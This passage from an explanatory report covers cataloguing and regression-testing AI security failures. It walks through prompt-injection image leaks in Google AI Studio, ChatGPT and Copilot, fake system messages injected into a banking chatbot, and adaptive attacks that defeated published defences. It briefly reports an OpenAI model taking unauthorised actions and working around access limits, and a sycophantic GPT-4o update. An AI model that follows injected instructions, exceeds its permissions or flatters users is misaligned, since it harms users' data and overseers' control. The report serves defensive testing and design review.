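| Condition that must stay true | AI Studio never loads an image from an address that the model wrote |
| Rejected fixes | Google's: unknown. Approving every Google address would repeat Bard's mistake |
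| Remaining risk | Links that a user might click: unknown. Other ways of displaying answers: unknown |
| Linked test | Google's: unknown. Proposed: upload the attack as HTML, as Markdown and as video, and fail the test if the browser contacts an outside server |
| Severity | Google's rating: unknown |
| Public labels | ATLAS AML.T0077, CWE-1426. CVE number: unknown |
| Related entries | The earlier AI Studio leak, Generative AI Studio, NotebookLM, Bard |
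| Owner | Unknown |
| Review | Date: unknown. Proposed trigger: any change to the code that displays answers |

Writing "unknown" is better than leaving a cell empty, because an empty cell could mean that nobody looked or that there was nothing to find. The origin of the flaw is the most serious unknown here, because it determines whether Google should investigate how a change got past its tests or check other products that have the same narrow repair.

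The proposed test includes video because Rehberger also triggered the leak with instructions shown in video frames, as Embrace The Red describes. A filter that inspected only uploaded text would have missed them. Google's fix works for both kinds of file because it acts on the model's answer, regardless of what the model read.

Under "related entries", the AI Studio entry lists Generative AI Studio, a separate Google product for business customers. Embrace The Red's *Google Cloud Vertex AI* describes the same leak in that product and reports that Google apparently fixed it by no longer displaying images or links. A reader who followed this reference would find a stricter fix that Google had already tried.

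### How general the pattern should be

The AI Studio finding could lead to any of these statements of the attack pattern:

- Narrow: "A text file uploaded to AI Studio asks for an HTML image on an outside server."
- Middle: "After reading text from outside, the model can determine an address that the product contacts without any action by the user."
- Broad: "The product does not properly check the model's output."

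The narrow statement is accurate, but it doesn't cover Rehberger's own video demonstration, Markdown images, or any other product. A NotebookLM designer who read it would reasonably conclude that it didn't apply to NotebookLM.

The broad statement covers a wide range of failures but is nearly useless in a design review meeting. It is close to MITRE's definition of CWE-1426, which describes a product that doesn't sufficiently check its model's outputs against its security, content or privacy policy. That definition fits both the image leak and a chatbot that insults customers. A designer can also answer it with "We have an output filter," which the Copilot team could truthfully have said before EchoLeak.

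A designer can check the middle statement against a diagram of the product by marking where outside text enters and which parts contact other servers. The statement covers the Markdown, HTML and video versions in AI Studio. It also covers SearchLeak, where the address belonged to Bing, and the attack in which Claude spelled out a user's name by choosing links. In that attack Claude chose addresses without writing any, so a pattern that used "write" instead of "determine" would have needed revision in July 2026.

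One way to find this level is to start with the narrow statement and remove one detail at a time, checking whether the attack would still work. It works without the text file, because a video also works, and it works without HTML or AI Studio. It fails if the model can't influence any address that the product contacts, so that detail has to stay. The method depends on knowing some variants, so the first version of a pattern will often be too narrow.

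The middle statement excludes links that the user has to click. Dropping "without any action by the user" would include them, but then nearly every assistant that shows links would match, and reviewers would soon learn to ignore the question. Clickable links probably need their own entry, with different fixes.

MITRE reached a similar compromise for ordinary software. It sorts weaknesses into levels by how many details they specify, such as the behaviour, the technology or the programming language. A "class" specifies one or two, a "base" weakness two or three, and a "variant" three to five. MITRE prefers the base level for recording the root cause of a real vulnerability. But CWE-1426 is a base weakness, so an entry at the preferred level may still not give a designer a useful question to ask.

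### What the public catalogues classify

Several public catalogues offer ready-made labels. Each was built for a particular purpose, and none was meant to replace a company's own entries.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) describes what attackers do to AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, modelled it on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. The data file is now at version 2026.07. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, which covers the 2026.05 release, counts 16 tactics, about 101 techniques and 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) says that ATLAS now has monthly releases and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones.

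The image leak has its own ATLAS technique, AML.T0077. MITRE's *LLM Response Rendering* defines it as getting a model to include private information that the user can't see once the program displays the answer, and mentions both Markdown and HTML images. This makes the label useful for searching, though not much help with repair. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, doesn't yet link the technique to any defences. The ATLAS case study on Bard, as copied by PromptRiskDB, reports that Google fixed the leak, but its explanation that the fix filters data out of image addresses is only a guess, as one would expect from a catalogue written by outsiders.

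ATLAS fits badly when there is no attacker. Microsoft's red team tested how a chatbot responds to a user in distress and, using ATLAS terms where it could, classified the conversations under the tactic "Defense Evasion", even though a person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts isn't evading anything.

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, classifies mistakes in products. Version 4.20, from April 2026, includes *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a group of 17 of the list's 944 weaknesses. Only four are specific to AI. The other 13 are familiar problems such as server-side request forgery and excessive privileges. MITRE says that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from ordinary weaknesses like these, and that it is still hard to distinguish AI attacks from the weaknesses they exploit.

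Prompt injection through emails and web pages, the kind behind most of the leaks described so far, has no settled place in CWE. The closest entry, CWE-1427, covers prompts built so that the model can't distinguish the developer's instructions from other text, and MITRE lists "prompt injection" as another name for it. But MITRE warns in its notes on the entry that a different weakness may be the root cause when the text came from an untrusted third party or the attack was a jailbreak.

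People filing real cases often have to use categories that fit imperfectly. A record in GCVE, a vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the programming tool Eclipse Theia that could lead to a Markdown image leak. It lists CWE-1427 and an older category for including material from untrusted sources, but not CWE-1426, the best match for the AI Studio leak, so a search for CWE-1426 would miss this similar case. CIRCL, another vulnerability database, shows just 29 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, which probably reflects how people file reports more than how rare prompt injection is.

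The Theia record has a CVE number, a shared identifier for one particular vulnerability, and lists versions before 1.71.0 as affected. Such a record works well for software that customers install and update themselves. It works less well for a hosted product like AI Studio, because Google changes it for everyone at once and customers have no version number to check. Flaws in hosted products can still receive CVE numbers, as EchoLeak did, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that no flaw existed.

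OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a 2025 top-ten list for language-model applications and another, dated 2026, for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools. Gautam argues in *Advancing AI Red Teaming* that classifying a prompt injection that passes through several tools under an older web category leaves out how the system failed. His employer, HackerOne, sells a testing service that uses the new lists, but his point is reasonable. But the lists are short and broad. The AI Studio leak fits under prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and improper output handling, so two careful people could easily classify it differently.

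The AI Vulnerability Database, an open project, comes closest to the structure of an internal record. It separates a "vulnerability", a general way AI systems fail, from a "report", which gives one example with evidence. The two correspond roughly to an attack pattern and a finding. Its categories also include ethical and performance failures, which a security list would leave out. But because the collection is public, a reviewer can't learn from it which condition inside a company's own product has to stay true.

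The company should treat public labels as search tags, allow several per entry, and describe the pattern in its own words. Each entry should record the label's name and number and the catalogue's version. Microsoft's case studies use the ATLAS tactic "ML Model Access", which ATLAS has since renamed "AI Model Access", so a search for one name would miss the other.

### A standard form for outside reports

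*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for outside researchers and users to report AI flaws. They enter the system version, the time, a description of the flaw, the policy that the behaviour violates and an estimate of how common the flaw is. The term "flaw" is deliberately broad, so the form also covers a biased answer that no attacker provoked.

The policy field is a useful addition to Microsoft's headings. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that judging harmful content requires a detailed policy, because people disagree about what counts as harm, but their scheme has no field for naming that policy. An outside reporter cannot supply the fix location, the rejected fixes or the owner, so a company could use the proposed form for intake and add those fields later. It shouldn't reject reports with empty fields, since users who run into a failure by accident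 rarely know the model version.

### Severity

Security teams often rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10 based on factors such as how an attacker reaches the system, whether the victim has to do anything, and what the attacker gains. Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration Vulnerabilities in LLM apps (Bing Chat, ChatGPT, Claude)* puts the image leak in the "High" band. CVSS has no field for success rate, so an attack that works once in fifty attempts can get the same score as one that works every time. The entry therefore has to give the rate separately.

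A severity rating can also go out of date when the product gains a feature. Rehberger found an image leak in the assistant in Google Colab, a service for writing and running code in shared notebooks. The assistant didn't yet read the notebooks, so a stranger had no easy way to plant instructions. According to Embrace The Red, he reported the leak anyway because he was certain Google would add this ability, and told Google the severity would then be high. Google fixed the leak without paying a reward. When the assistant began reading notebooks, prompt injection worked, but Google had already fixed the automatic image leak.

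An entry should therefore record who gave the rating, when and why, and what change would raise it. For Colab, that change would have been recorded as "High if the assistant reads notebook contents." If the entry had only said "Low", the team adding that feature would not have learned from it that the feature raised the rating. Gautam describes a related problem among compliance staff, who assume the worst when they can't tell from a finding how exploitable it is, so different parts of a company end up with different priorities.

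### Reports that the vendor rejects

OpenAI first received Rehberger's report of the image leak on April 9, 2023, and decided on "won't fix". By his account, the company told him that displaying such images was a feature and that it planned no changes. OpenAI's reasoning isn't public. The argument has some merit, since people want to see images and an attack was harder to deliver before ChatGPT could read web pages. But Rehberger had warned OpenAI that plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, would let attackers exploit the leak remotely, and he demonstrated this soon afterwards. OpenAI started to address the leak in December, about eight months after the report.

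Microsoft rejected a similar report in November 2025. Checkmarx's *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes how the security company got Copilot Chat to leak a secret key from a programmer's working environment through an image. In the reply Checkmarx published, Microsoft says the attack needs several non-default user actions, doesn't reproduce reliably, and comes with warnings to the user. It also assumes that people review and trust the code they choose to run. Microsoft shared the report with its engineers but didn't class it as a vulnerability.

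Some of these reasons are fair. Checkmarx concedes that getting the assistant to read the hostile material can be complicated, and Microsoft's 2023 fix to Bing Chat addressed an attack that needed only a web page. Unreliable reproduction is a weaker reason, because language models' outputs naturally vary and an attacker who can try many times or target many people doesn't need every attempt to work.

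Checkmarx also reported to Google that Gemini would display links that would leak private data if the user clicked them. Google closed the report after four days as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", but in its final response it said the risk was too low to track as a security bug. These reasons differ because a low risk may grow, whereas the feasibility of a fix depends on what the product has to do. Google had apparently removed clickable links from Generative AI Studio, so a fix was possible at least there. "Infeasible" may have meant that people who search the web with a general assistant would miss links much more than developers testing prompts would. Checkmarx accepts Google's answer but thinks users should receive a warning.

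Leaving out every rejected report would have kept the ChatGPT image leak out of OpenAI's record for eight months, while OpenAI was adding features that made the leak more dangerous. Keeping rejected reports does have drawbacks. Many reports are mistaken, and reviewers will stop reading a record full of them. Engineers may also resent having to revisit a past decision at every review.

What happens to a rejected report should depend on why it was rejected. If the behaviour is real and the company has chosen to accept it, the report belongs in the record with the reason and a condition for reopening it. If engineers couldn't reproduce the behaviour, they should keep the original material and the number of attempts, because a later report may supply the missing information. A report that is plainly wrong can stay in the intake system, where it will help someone recognise the same claim if it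 is submitted again. Not every rejected report needs a test or a question in design review.

For the 2023 ChatGPT report, the entry could have been short: "Accepted behaviour, because image display is a feature. Reopen when ChatGPT can read text from strangers." The team preparing plugins would have come across that condition before release.

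## Turning recorded failures into automated tests

Each entry links to a regression test that tries to reproduce the recorded failure after later changes. Software teams have tested for ordinary bugs this way for decades, and much of the method works for AI products too. AI products are harder to test, though, because their answers vary between runs and attackers can reword an attack.

### From an entry to a test

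The Google AI Studio leak is a convenient example because its entry already proposes a test. To make the scenario repeatable, the engineer first writes a folder of performance reviews, hides the attacker's instructions in one of them, and saves the folder with the application's prompt, the settings and the user's question. The employees should be invented, and each review should include a unique code word. A company machine that only records requests plays the role of the attacker's server. Tools that send email or delete files also need harmless replacements, because the attack will eventually succeed during a test.

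The engineer then makes variants by changing one detail at a time, for example by replacing HTML with Markdown or a text file with a video. Each variant has to work on a copy of the product without the fix, because one that fails there can't be used to check whether the fix is still in place.

The next choice is the judge, which decides whether an attempt succeeded. In this example, the judge can be the company's server, which either received a code word or didn't. Deep, Emmons and colleagues used a similar judge in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). They put three secrets in a model's instructions, and a program searched every answer for them. The search took milliseconds and always gave the same answer the same score, but it would miss a secret the model had disguised, for example by spelling it backwards.

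A test can't detect harmful advice by searching for a code word, so another model often judges the answers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks can fool these judges too, and they checked every successful attack in their study by hand. Checking by hand is too much work for every release, but people can label a few hundred answers and compare their labels with the judge's whenever the judge changes.

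After setting a pass threshold, the engineer decides when the test should run. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests, including past failures, that runs whenever the model, the prompt templates, the retrieval ranking or much of the document collection changes. A new model may word its refusals differently, so the tests check for broken constraints, such as an increase in leaked data, rather than changes in wording. The image leak test should also run when the tools, filters or display code change.

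In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti (2026) points out that providers update hosted models without changing the version name. Companies that rent a model therefore also need to run tests on a schedule. Chishti recommends a checkpoint that blocks an update until it meets set standards, and his exploratory trials on several model versions suggest that targeted tests can find declines that don't show up in overall scores. *ReCatcher* (2025) found such a decline in code writing, where GPT-4o was worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing imports (the lines that load a program's libraries). This wasn't a security failure, but it shows that a newer model may not keep every strength of the old one.

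Each attack test also needs a companion test of normal use, because a product that refuses to read any document will pass every injection test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule when testing AI agents that repaired vulnerable web applications. A repair counted only if the attack failed and the service still worked. In AI Studio, the companion test would be to summarize the same reviews with the hidden instructions removed.

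### From PyRIT to RAMPART

At Microsoft, this kind of testing moved from specialists to product teams. The company's red team developed PyRIT, an open-source framework, because it had too many products to test by hand. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, PyRIT supplies prompts, converts them into other encodings, runs automated attacks and scores the answers. Running many attacks also helped the team estimate how likely a failure was.

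PyRIT is mainly for security researchers examining a finished system. In May 2026 Microsoft released RAMPART, which builds on PyRIT but is for engineers still developing the product. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that an engineer writes each scenario as a test in pytest, a common tool for testing Python programs. The test connects to the agent through a small adapter, runs an interaction and checks what happened. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, RAMPART runs the tests on every code change, and Microsoft used it internally before the release. Microsoft wanted to make incident response "a repeatable engineering process".

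### Checks of code and checks of model behaviour

The AI Studio test described above runs the whole product, but a smaller test can check much of the same behavior without a model. The engineer writes the answer a model would give if it followed the attacker's instructions, including an image address on the recording server, and passes it to the display code. If the server receives a request, the test fails. One run is usually enough because the code does the same thing each time. The attacker's wording doesn't matter either, because the engineer assumes the attack has already worked on the model.

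This matches how Microsoft describes its own designs, which are supposed to prevent harm even when an injection succeeds. Google (2025) made a similar choice for its Gemini assistant. The assistant identifies images on outside servers and does not display them, a rule that an engineer can check directly.

An experiment by Deep and colleagues shows how much more reliable a code check can be than a test that sends attacks to the model. They combined several defences, including a filter that blocked any answer containing pieces of the model's instructions. None of 5,000 attacks leaked anything with the filter in place, but 23 (about 0.5%) did without it. At that rate, a regression test that sent 59 attacks to the model would still pass about three times in four if the filter were missing. A code check could give the filter one answer containing part of the instructions and see immediately whether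 the filter blocked it.

The same study also shows how a code check can be overrated. In the full experiment, the judge recorded no leaks past the filter in 15,000 attacks, but the two looked for much the same text, so a disguised secret could have passed both. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose testing tools they recommend.

A code check covers only the path it tests. In the SearchLeak attack on Copilot, an image loaded while the answer was still arriving, so a test that gave the display code a finished answer would have passed. The engineer needs to send the answer in pieces, repeat the check in every app that displays answers, and try the approved hosts that might forward a request.

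Some failures, including biased pictures, bad medical advice and most jailbreaks, can't be tested by checking code. Microsoft also considers detecting injected instructions with certainty an open research problem. These cases require tests of the model's behaviour, repeated many times.

### How many runs a test needs

If an attack works with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, it fails in all n runs with probability (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, a team would see 20 clean runs 36% of the time even though the attack still works. With 59 runs, that chance falls to about 5%.

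| Attack's success rate per run | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Chance that 59 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | Almost zero | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 94% | 2,995 |

If an attack fails in all n runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n. After 300 failures in a row, the attack could therefore still work about 1% of the time, so an attacker who emailed 10,000 customers might succeed with 100 of them.

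The bound applies only to the wording and settings the engineer tested. It also requires independent runs. If the system stores its first answer and returns it again, 300 runs give no more evidence than one. The same is nearly true when the temperature is zero, because the model then gives almost the same answer every time.

### Setting a release threshold

A single failure of a code check should block the release. That rule is often too strict for model behaviour, because a prompt or classifier may only make an attack less likely to succeed. Suppose a fix reduced an attack's success rate to 2% and the company accepted the remaining risk. If a single successful attack in 59 runs blocked a release, about 70% of releases would be blocked even with the fix intact.

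A better rule compares the new rate with the accepted one. With 200 runs, for example, the company could block any release that shows ten or more successes. At the accepted rate of 2%, this would block fewer than 1% of releases. If the rate had risen to 10%, the release would pass about 0.4% of the time, but if it had risen to 5%, the release would pass 45% of the time. Catching that smaller rise reliably would require more runs.

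Large collections of tests also produce frequent false alarms, even when each test rarely fails by mistake. Suppose a company has 200 independent tests, each with a 1% chance of failing when nothing is wrong. The chance that none of them fails is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so about 87% of clean releases trigger at least one false alarm. Engineers who see false alarms at most releases will stop taking alarms seriously.

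To keep the total at 5%, each test's false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 4,000. With the same number of runs, tests that strict would miss more real regressions. Repeating only the tests that failed often takes less compute. If an alarm requires two failures in a row, each with a 1% chance on a clean release, about 2% of clean releases trigger one. The second round should use more runs than the first, so that a real regression doesn't pass by luck.

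The team has to agree in advance on the rule for repeating a test. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 36% chance of going undetected in a 20-run test. If the team can repeat the whole test three times and keep the best result, the chance of at least one pass rises to 74%. The team should therefore keep all the results on file, including those from before the repeat.

None of this determines what failure rate is acceptable, and Chishti lists setting reliable thresholds for systems whose output varies as an open research problem. A 2% chance of failure may be tolerable if the result is a rude sentence, but it is not if the system leaks someone's password resets. Design review can settle who may approve a release despite a failed test.

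Cost also affects how often to run the tests, since 200 tests with 200 runs each require 40,000 conversations with the model. A sensible schedule would be to run the code checks on every change, a sample of the behaviour tests on every prompt edit, and the full set before a new model goes live.

### OpenAI's tests from its own incidents

Few developers have described how they turned their own incidents into tests. One account is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes took unauthorised actions and worked around restrictions on its access. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour.

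OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial tests, which it calls "incident-derived evaluations". It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, added a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it, and gave users more control. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. After this, it restored limited access.

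OpenAI's more important claim is that improving on the tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it published no figures to support this. It didn't say how many tests there were, how many situations it replayed, or how often the model misbehaved before and after the changes. The other safeguards also changed during the same period, so even a large improvement wouldn't show how much the tests had contributed. When OpenAI published its account, the model had been back in use for only weeks.

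The replay is harder to interpret than a test of display code. OpenAI acknowledges that the model didn't always repeat the unwanted action, partly because of chance and partly because the rebuilt situations were imperfect. This matters less for testing the monitor, if OpenAI counted only actions the model attempted. To learn whether the model had improved, OpenAI would need to run the old and new versions many times in the same rebuilt situations.

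The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the account. But he noted that the new tests partly matched failures OpenAI had already seen, and worried that fixing problems one by one would leave the model's underlying tendency in place. OpenAI accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A test set made from old attacks measures resistance to the wording of those attacks. Nasr and colleagues showed how misleading this can be by retesting 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They followed the original evaluations where they could, but used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker observes how the defence responds and adjusts the next attempt. Some of the attacks came from software, and others from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

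Spotlighting, the Microsoft defence that marks outside text, let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a defence that trains the model to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Even PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, let through 71% of the adaptive attacks. On a selected set of cases, human participants collectively succeeded every time, while automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

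These attackers had advantages that many real attackers lack. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power, and when they attacked a filter, their software could read the filter's confidence score. They also caution against comparing the percentages for different defences.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. For each defence, the study took the highest success rate of any attack. On Qwen3-4B, a small language model, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Both studies tested PIGuard and MetaSecAlign, but in this one adaptive attacks succeeded against them no more than 50% of the time. The size of the gap evidently depends on the model and the strength of the attack.

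The length of a test also matters. Deep and colleagues tested defences with an automated attacker that made ten attempts per round. After 25 rounds, every defence without the output filter had begun to leak, but only the unprotected model had revealed all the protected information. Five defences later leaked most or all of it, the first in round 39 and the last in round 277. Each time, there were minor leaks for a long period before a sudden large one.

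The researchers conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. But in their own data, the combined defences without the output filter leaked only fragments in 5,000 attacks, so layers of weak defences may be more effective than the researchers suggest.

Fixed tests are still useful for the narrower purpose of detecting when a known repair has been lost. If AI Studio starts loading outside images again, Rehberger's 2024 attack may reveal it as well as a new attack would. However, the share of old attacks that fail does not measure how secure the product is.

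### Rapid response and held-out cases

Generating many variants of a recorded failure makes a test less dependent on the original wording. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried this as a defence against jailbreaks. They expected that no defence would stop every jailbreak, so they wanted developers to notice new ones quickly and block the whole class each belonged to.

Researchers chose six attack strategies and gave the defences as little as one successful example of each. For each strategy, a language model then wrote 1,000 imitations aimed at various harmful requests. After the researchers trained a filter on these imitations, the success rate of new attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 for the same strategies and more than 15 for variants the filter had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

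Another filter, which matched patterns in the text, also worked well against the familiar attacks but lost much more of its effect on the unseen variants. A test set with only familiar attacks would have hidden that weakness. Writing more imitations helped far more than using a more capable model to write them. But the researchers prepared the unseen variants in advance, so the study doesn't show how well the filter would work against an attacker who adapted to it.

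Companies later adopted the idea. Anthropic included rapid response in its 2025 plan for the ASL-3 safeguards, which protect models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Gavish (2026) of Google writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve prompt injection once and move on. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, Google keeps a structured catalogue of vulnerabilities, expands new attacks into synthetic training data, and measures its defences by simulating attacks from start to finish.

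Variants that a company uses to train a defence make poor tests of it, because the model or filter may have learned those particular variants. The company therefore has to hold some cases out of training. A random split would put near-copies of one attack in both the training and test sets, so it is better to separate the cases by finding or by type of variant, for example by training a filter on text attacks and testing it on video. The engineers who write the prompts shouldn't see the held-out cases either. If they keep adjusting a prompt until those cases pass, the company has to replace the cases with new findings.

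### Automated red-teaming at Anthropic

Held-out cases are still fixed, and human adaptive testing is slow. An October 19, 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* suggests that software can now do some adaptive testing faster. Between April 20 and September 11, Anthropic ran bug bounties, paying outsiders for flaws they found in the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It compared their submissions with attacks from its own automated red-teaming system, using the same eight questions and three generations of filters.

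This gave 24 question-filter pairs. The automated system beat the best human submission on 23 of them and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties. Anthropic also judged the system's findings more substantial overall.

The result is striking, but it comes from the company that built both the filters and the attacker. The 24 pairs are weaker evidence than 24 separate trials, because they share eight questions and the filters probably have a lot in common. The update doesn't include the scoring method, the number of attempts or the cost, though Anthropic plans to publish more. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* asks for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions, so beating the best submission on one question at a time doesn't necessarily mean the attacker found a universal jailbreak.

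People did better than automated search in Nasr and colleagues' study a year earlier. The two studies' attacks and targets were too different for a direct comparison, but it is no longer safe to assume that only people can do this work well. If Anthropic's result holds up, companies could run an adaptive attack before releasing a new model or filter. One or two days is still too slow for every prompt edit, so those changes would continue to rely on fixed tests. The fix for each new attack the system discovers also needs a regression test.

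### Keeping tests useful and retiring them

Test cases can unintentionally end up in training data. *ASTRAL* (2025) warns that developers may train new models on published safety prompts, which makes those prompts useless for testing the same models. Keeping the record private prevents outside developers from training on it, but the company's own filter team will still want to train on the newest attacks. The entry should therefore state which cases have been used for training and which are held out.

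Tests can also become saturated, meaning that every version passes. A saturated benchmark is no longer useful for comparing models. A regression test should normally pass, but a year of passes could also mean that the test no longer works. The model may have learned the test's exact wording, or a change to file uploads may be keeping the hidden instructions from reaching the model.

Engineers can check whether a test would still detect the loss of a fix by switching off the fix in an isolated copy of the product and running the attack again. If the attack succeeds, the test still works. If the attack fails, the test needs a new variant of the attack or a repair, unless the attack uses an encoding that only a more capable model could read.

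A company can retire tests for features it has withdrawn and tests that a broader test makes unnecessary. In AI Studio, for example, a code check for outside images could replace dozens of slow tests that try to trick the model, if the check covers every display path. Other tests that never fail can run less often, perhaps only when the model changes. The entry should keep the retired test and the reason for retiring it, because a redesign may bring the feature back.

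## Using the record in design review

Few companies have published how they run design reviews, so the steps recommended here draw on general design rules and on what Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed about their practice.

### Which changes need a review

Teams are more likely to skip a design review for a change that looks like maintenance, such as a shorter prompt or a cheaper model, than for a new product.

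In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle, and concludes that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

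Taken literally, this would require a meeting for every edited sentence, and engineers would soon find ways around it. It would be more practical to use a short form for every change, with a few yes-or-no questions about what the feature can do. A meeting would be needed only if an answer has changed or the change affects a component that contains a recorded fix.

| Change | Why it looks too small to review | What can go wrong |
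|---|---|---|
| Prompt edit | Only the wording changes | The edit removes a sentence that a defence relies on |
| New tool | The assistant already has several | Private data gains a way out, or an attacker can trigger a new action |
| New data source | The feature works as before | Strangers can now write text that the model reads |
| Model swap | The new model has better test scores | A trained fix disappears, or the model can read an attack that the old one couldn't |
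| New display | Only the appearance changes | The new code loads images under different rules |
| Memory | Users no longer have to repeat themselves | An attacker's instructions carry over into later conversations |

The form wouldn't have caught the GPT-4o update, because training can make a model more flattering without giving it a new tool or data source. A retrained model therefore needs a review of its behaviour even if the answers on the form haven't changed. Reviewers also have to assess the combined update, since they would probably have approved each part on its own.

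Suppliers also make changes without filling in the company's form. For hosted models, the company has to rely on scheduled tests to detect changes. For outside tools, it can save the description that the reviewer approved and raise an alarm when the current one differs.

### What the designer submits

A diagram and a page or two of text describing the feature, its tools and the draft prompt are usually enough. The text should also include what the feature must never do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends this for the earliest stage of planning. For an email assistant, one rule might be "It never sends a message that the user hasn't read." Reviewers can check a design against that rule even if no attack in the record breaks it.

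The diagram has to cover more than the model. Daniels and Muneer (2026), in *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications*, describe how Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, tested a banking chatbot before its launch. The chatbot's conversation history passed through the user's side of the application and back to the server in a form that was easy to edit. The testers added fake system messages to the history, the model treated them as genuine, and the testers could then make unauthorised changes to accounts. A diagram with only a user, a model and a database would have left out this route. Daniels and Muneer recommend signing the history cryptographically, so that the server can detect edits, and discarding any system message that arrives from the user interface.

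For each tool, the designer should list the actions the feature needs alongside the actions the tool's login allows. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. An assistant that only has to read and draft email may have a login that also lets it delete the whole mailbox. A reviewer who sees both lists can ask for a narrower login.

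### Finding the entries that apply

The designer of an email assistant has no reason to search the record for "Markdown" or "NotebookLM". Product names and technical terms are poor search keys because an attack often returns in a product with a different name and different technology. It works better to search by what the feature can do:

- Does it read text that a stranger could have written?
- Can it reach private data?
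- Can anything it does or displays send information out?
- Can it act without a person's approval?
- Does it keep memory between conversations?

The record lists the properties each attack pattern needs, and a pattern applies to any feature that has all of them. A reviewer checking a feature with the first three properties will therefore find the image leak. For a feature that reads strangers' text and keeps memory, the reviewer will find the attacks that planted lasting instructions in ChatGPT and Copilot.

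Reviewers who search the record for systems that read untrusted text and act without approval will find a different group of cases. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a booking assistant that reads a description written by a hotel. The description could tell the assistant to book an expensive suite for a user who asked for a simple room, an attack that can succeed without leaking any private data.

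Some failures, such as sycophancy, biased pictures and bad medical advice, need none of the five properties and can occur in a chatbot with no tools. Under the subset rule, their entries would come up in every review, so those entries need tags for subject and audience instead, such as "gives health advice" or "makes pictures of people".

The search should also return patterns that the feature matches in all but one property. In the Google Colab case, the missing property was exposure to untrusted text, which the assistant gained when it became able to read notebooks. Reviewers can record the missing property in their decision and reopen the review if the feature later gains it.

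A wrong "no" on the form hides every entry that depends on that property. The question about sending information out probably causes the most trouble, because a designer may think only of email and forget that loading an image contacts a server. Strangers' text can also appear in things that don't look like documents, such as the file names and calendar invitations that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include. The reviewer should therefore compare each answer with the diagram and treat "not sure" as "yes".

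### Three general rules for agents

People who have studied many of these findings have condensed them into rules that a reviewer can apply without a record. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) gave a name to the three conditions behind the image leak: private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He listed 17 products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft. One of them, GitHub's official connector for AI agents, met all three conditions by itself. It could read issues that anyone can post on a public project, open private code, and publish what it found in a proposed code change.

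The trifecta covers only data theft, as Willison acknowledges in a later post. It doesn't cover an agent that reads a hostile email and deletes the user's files.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third condition to include changing anything, as well as communicating. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

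- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

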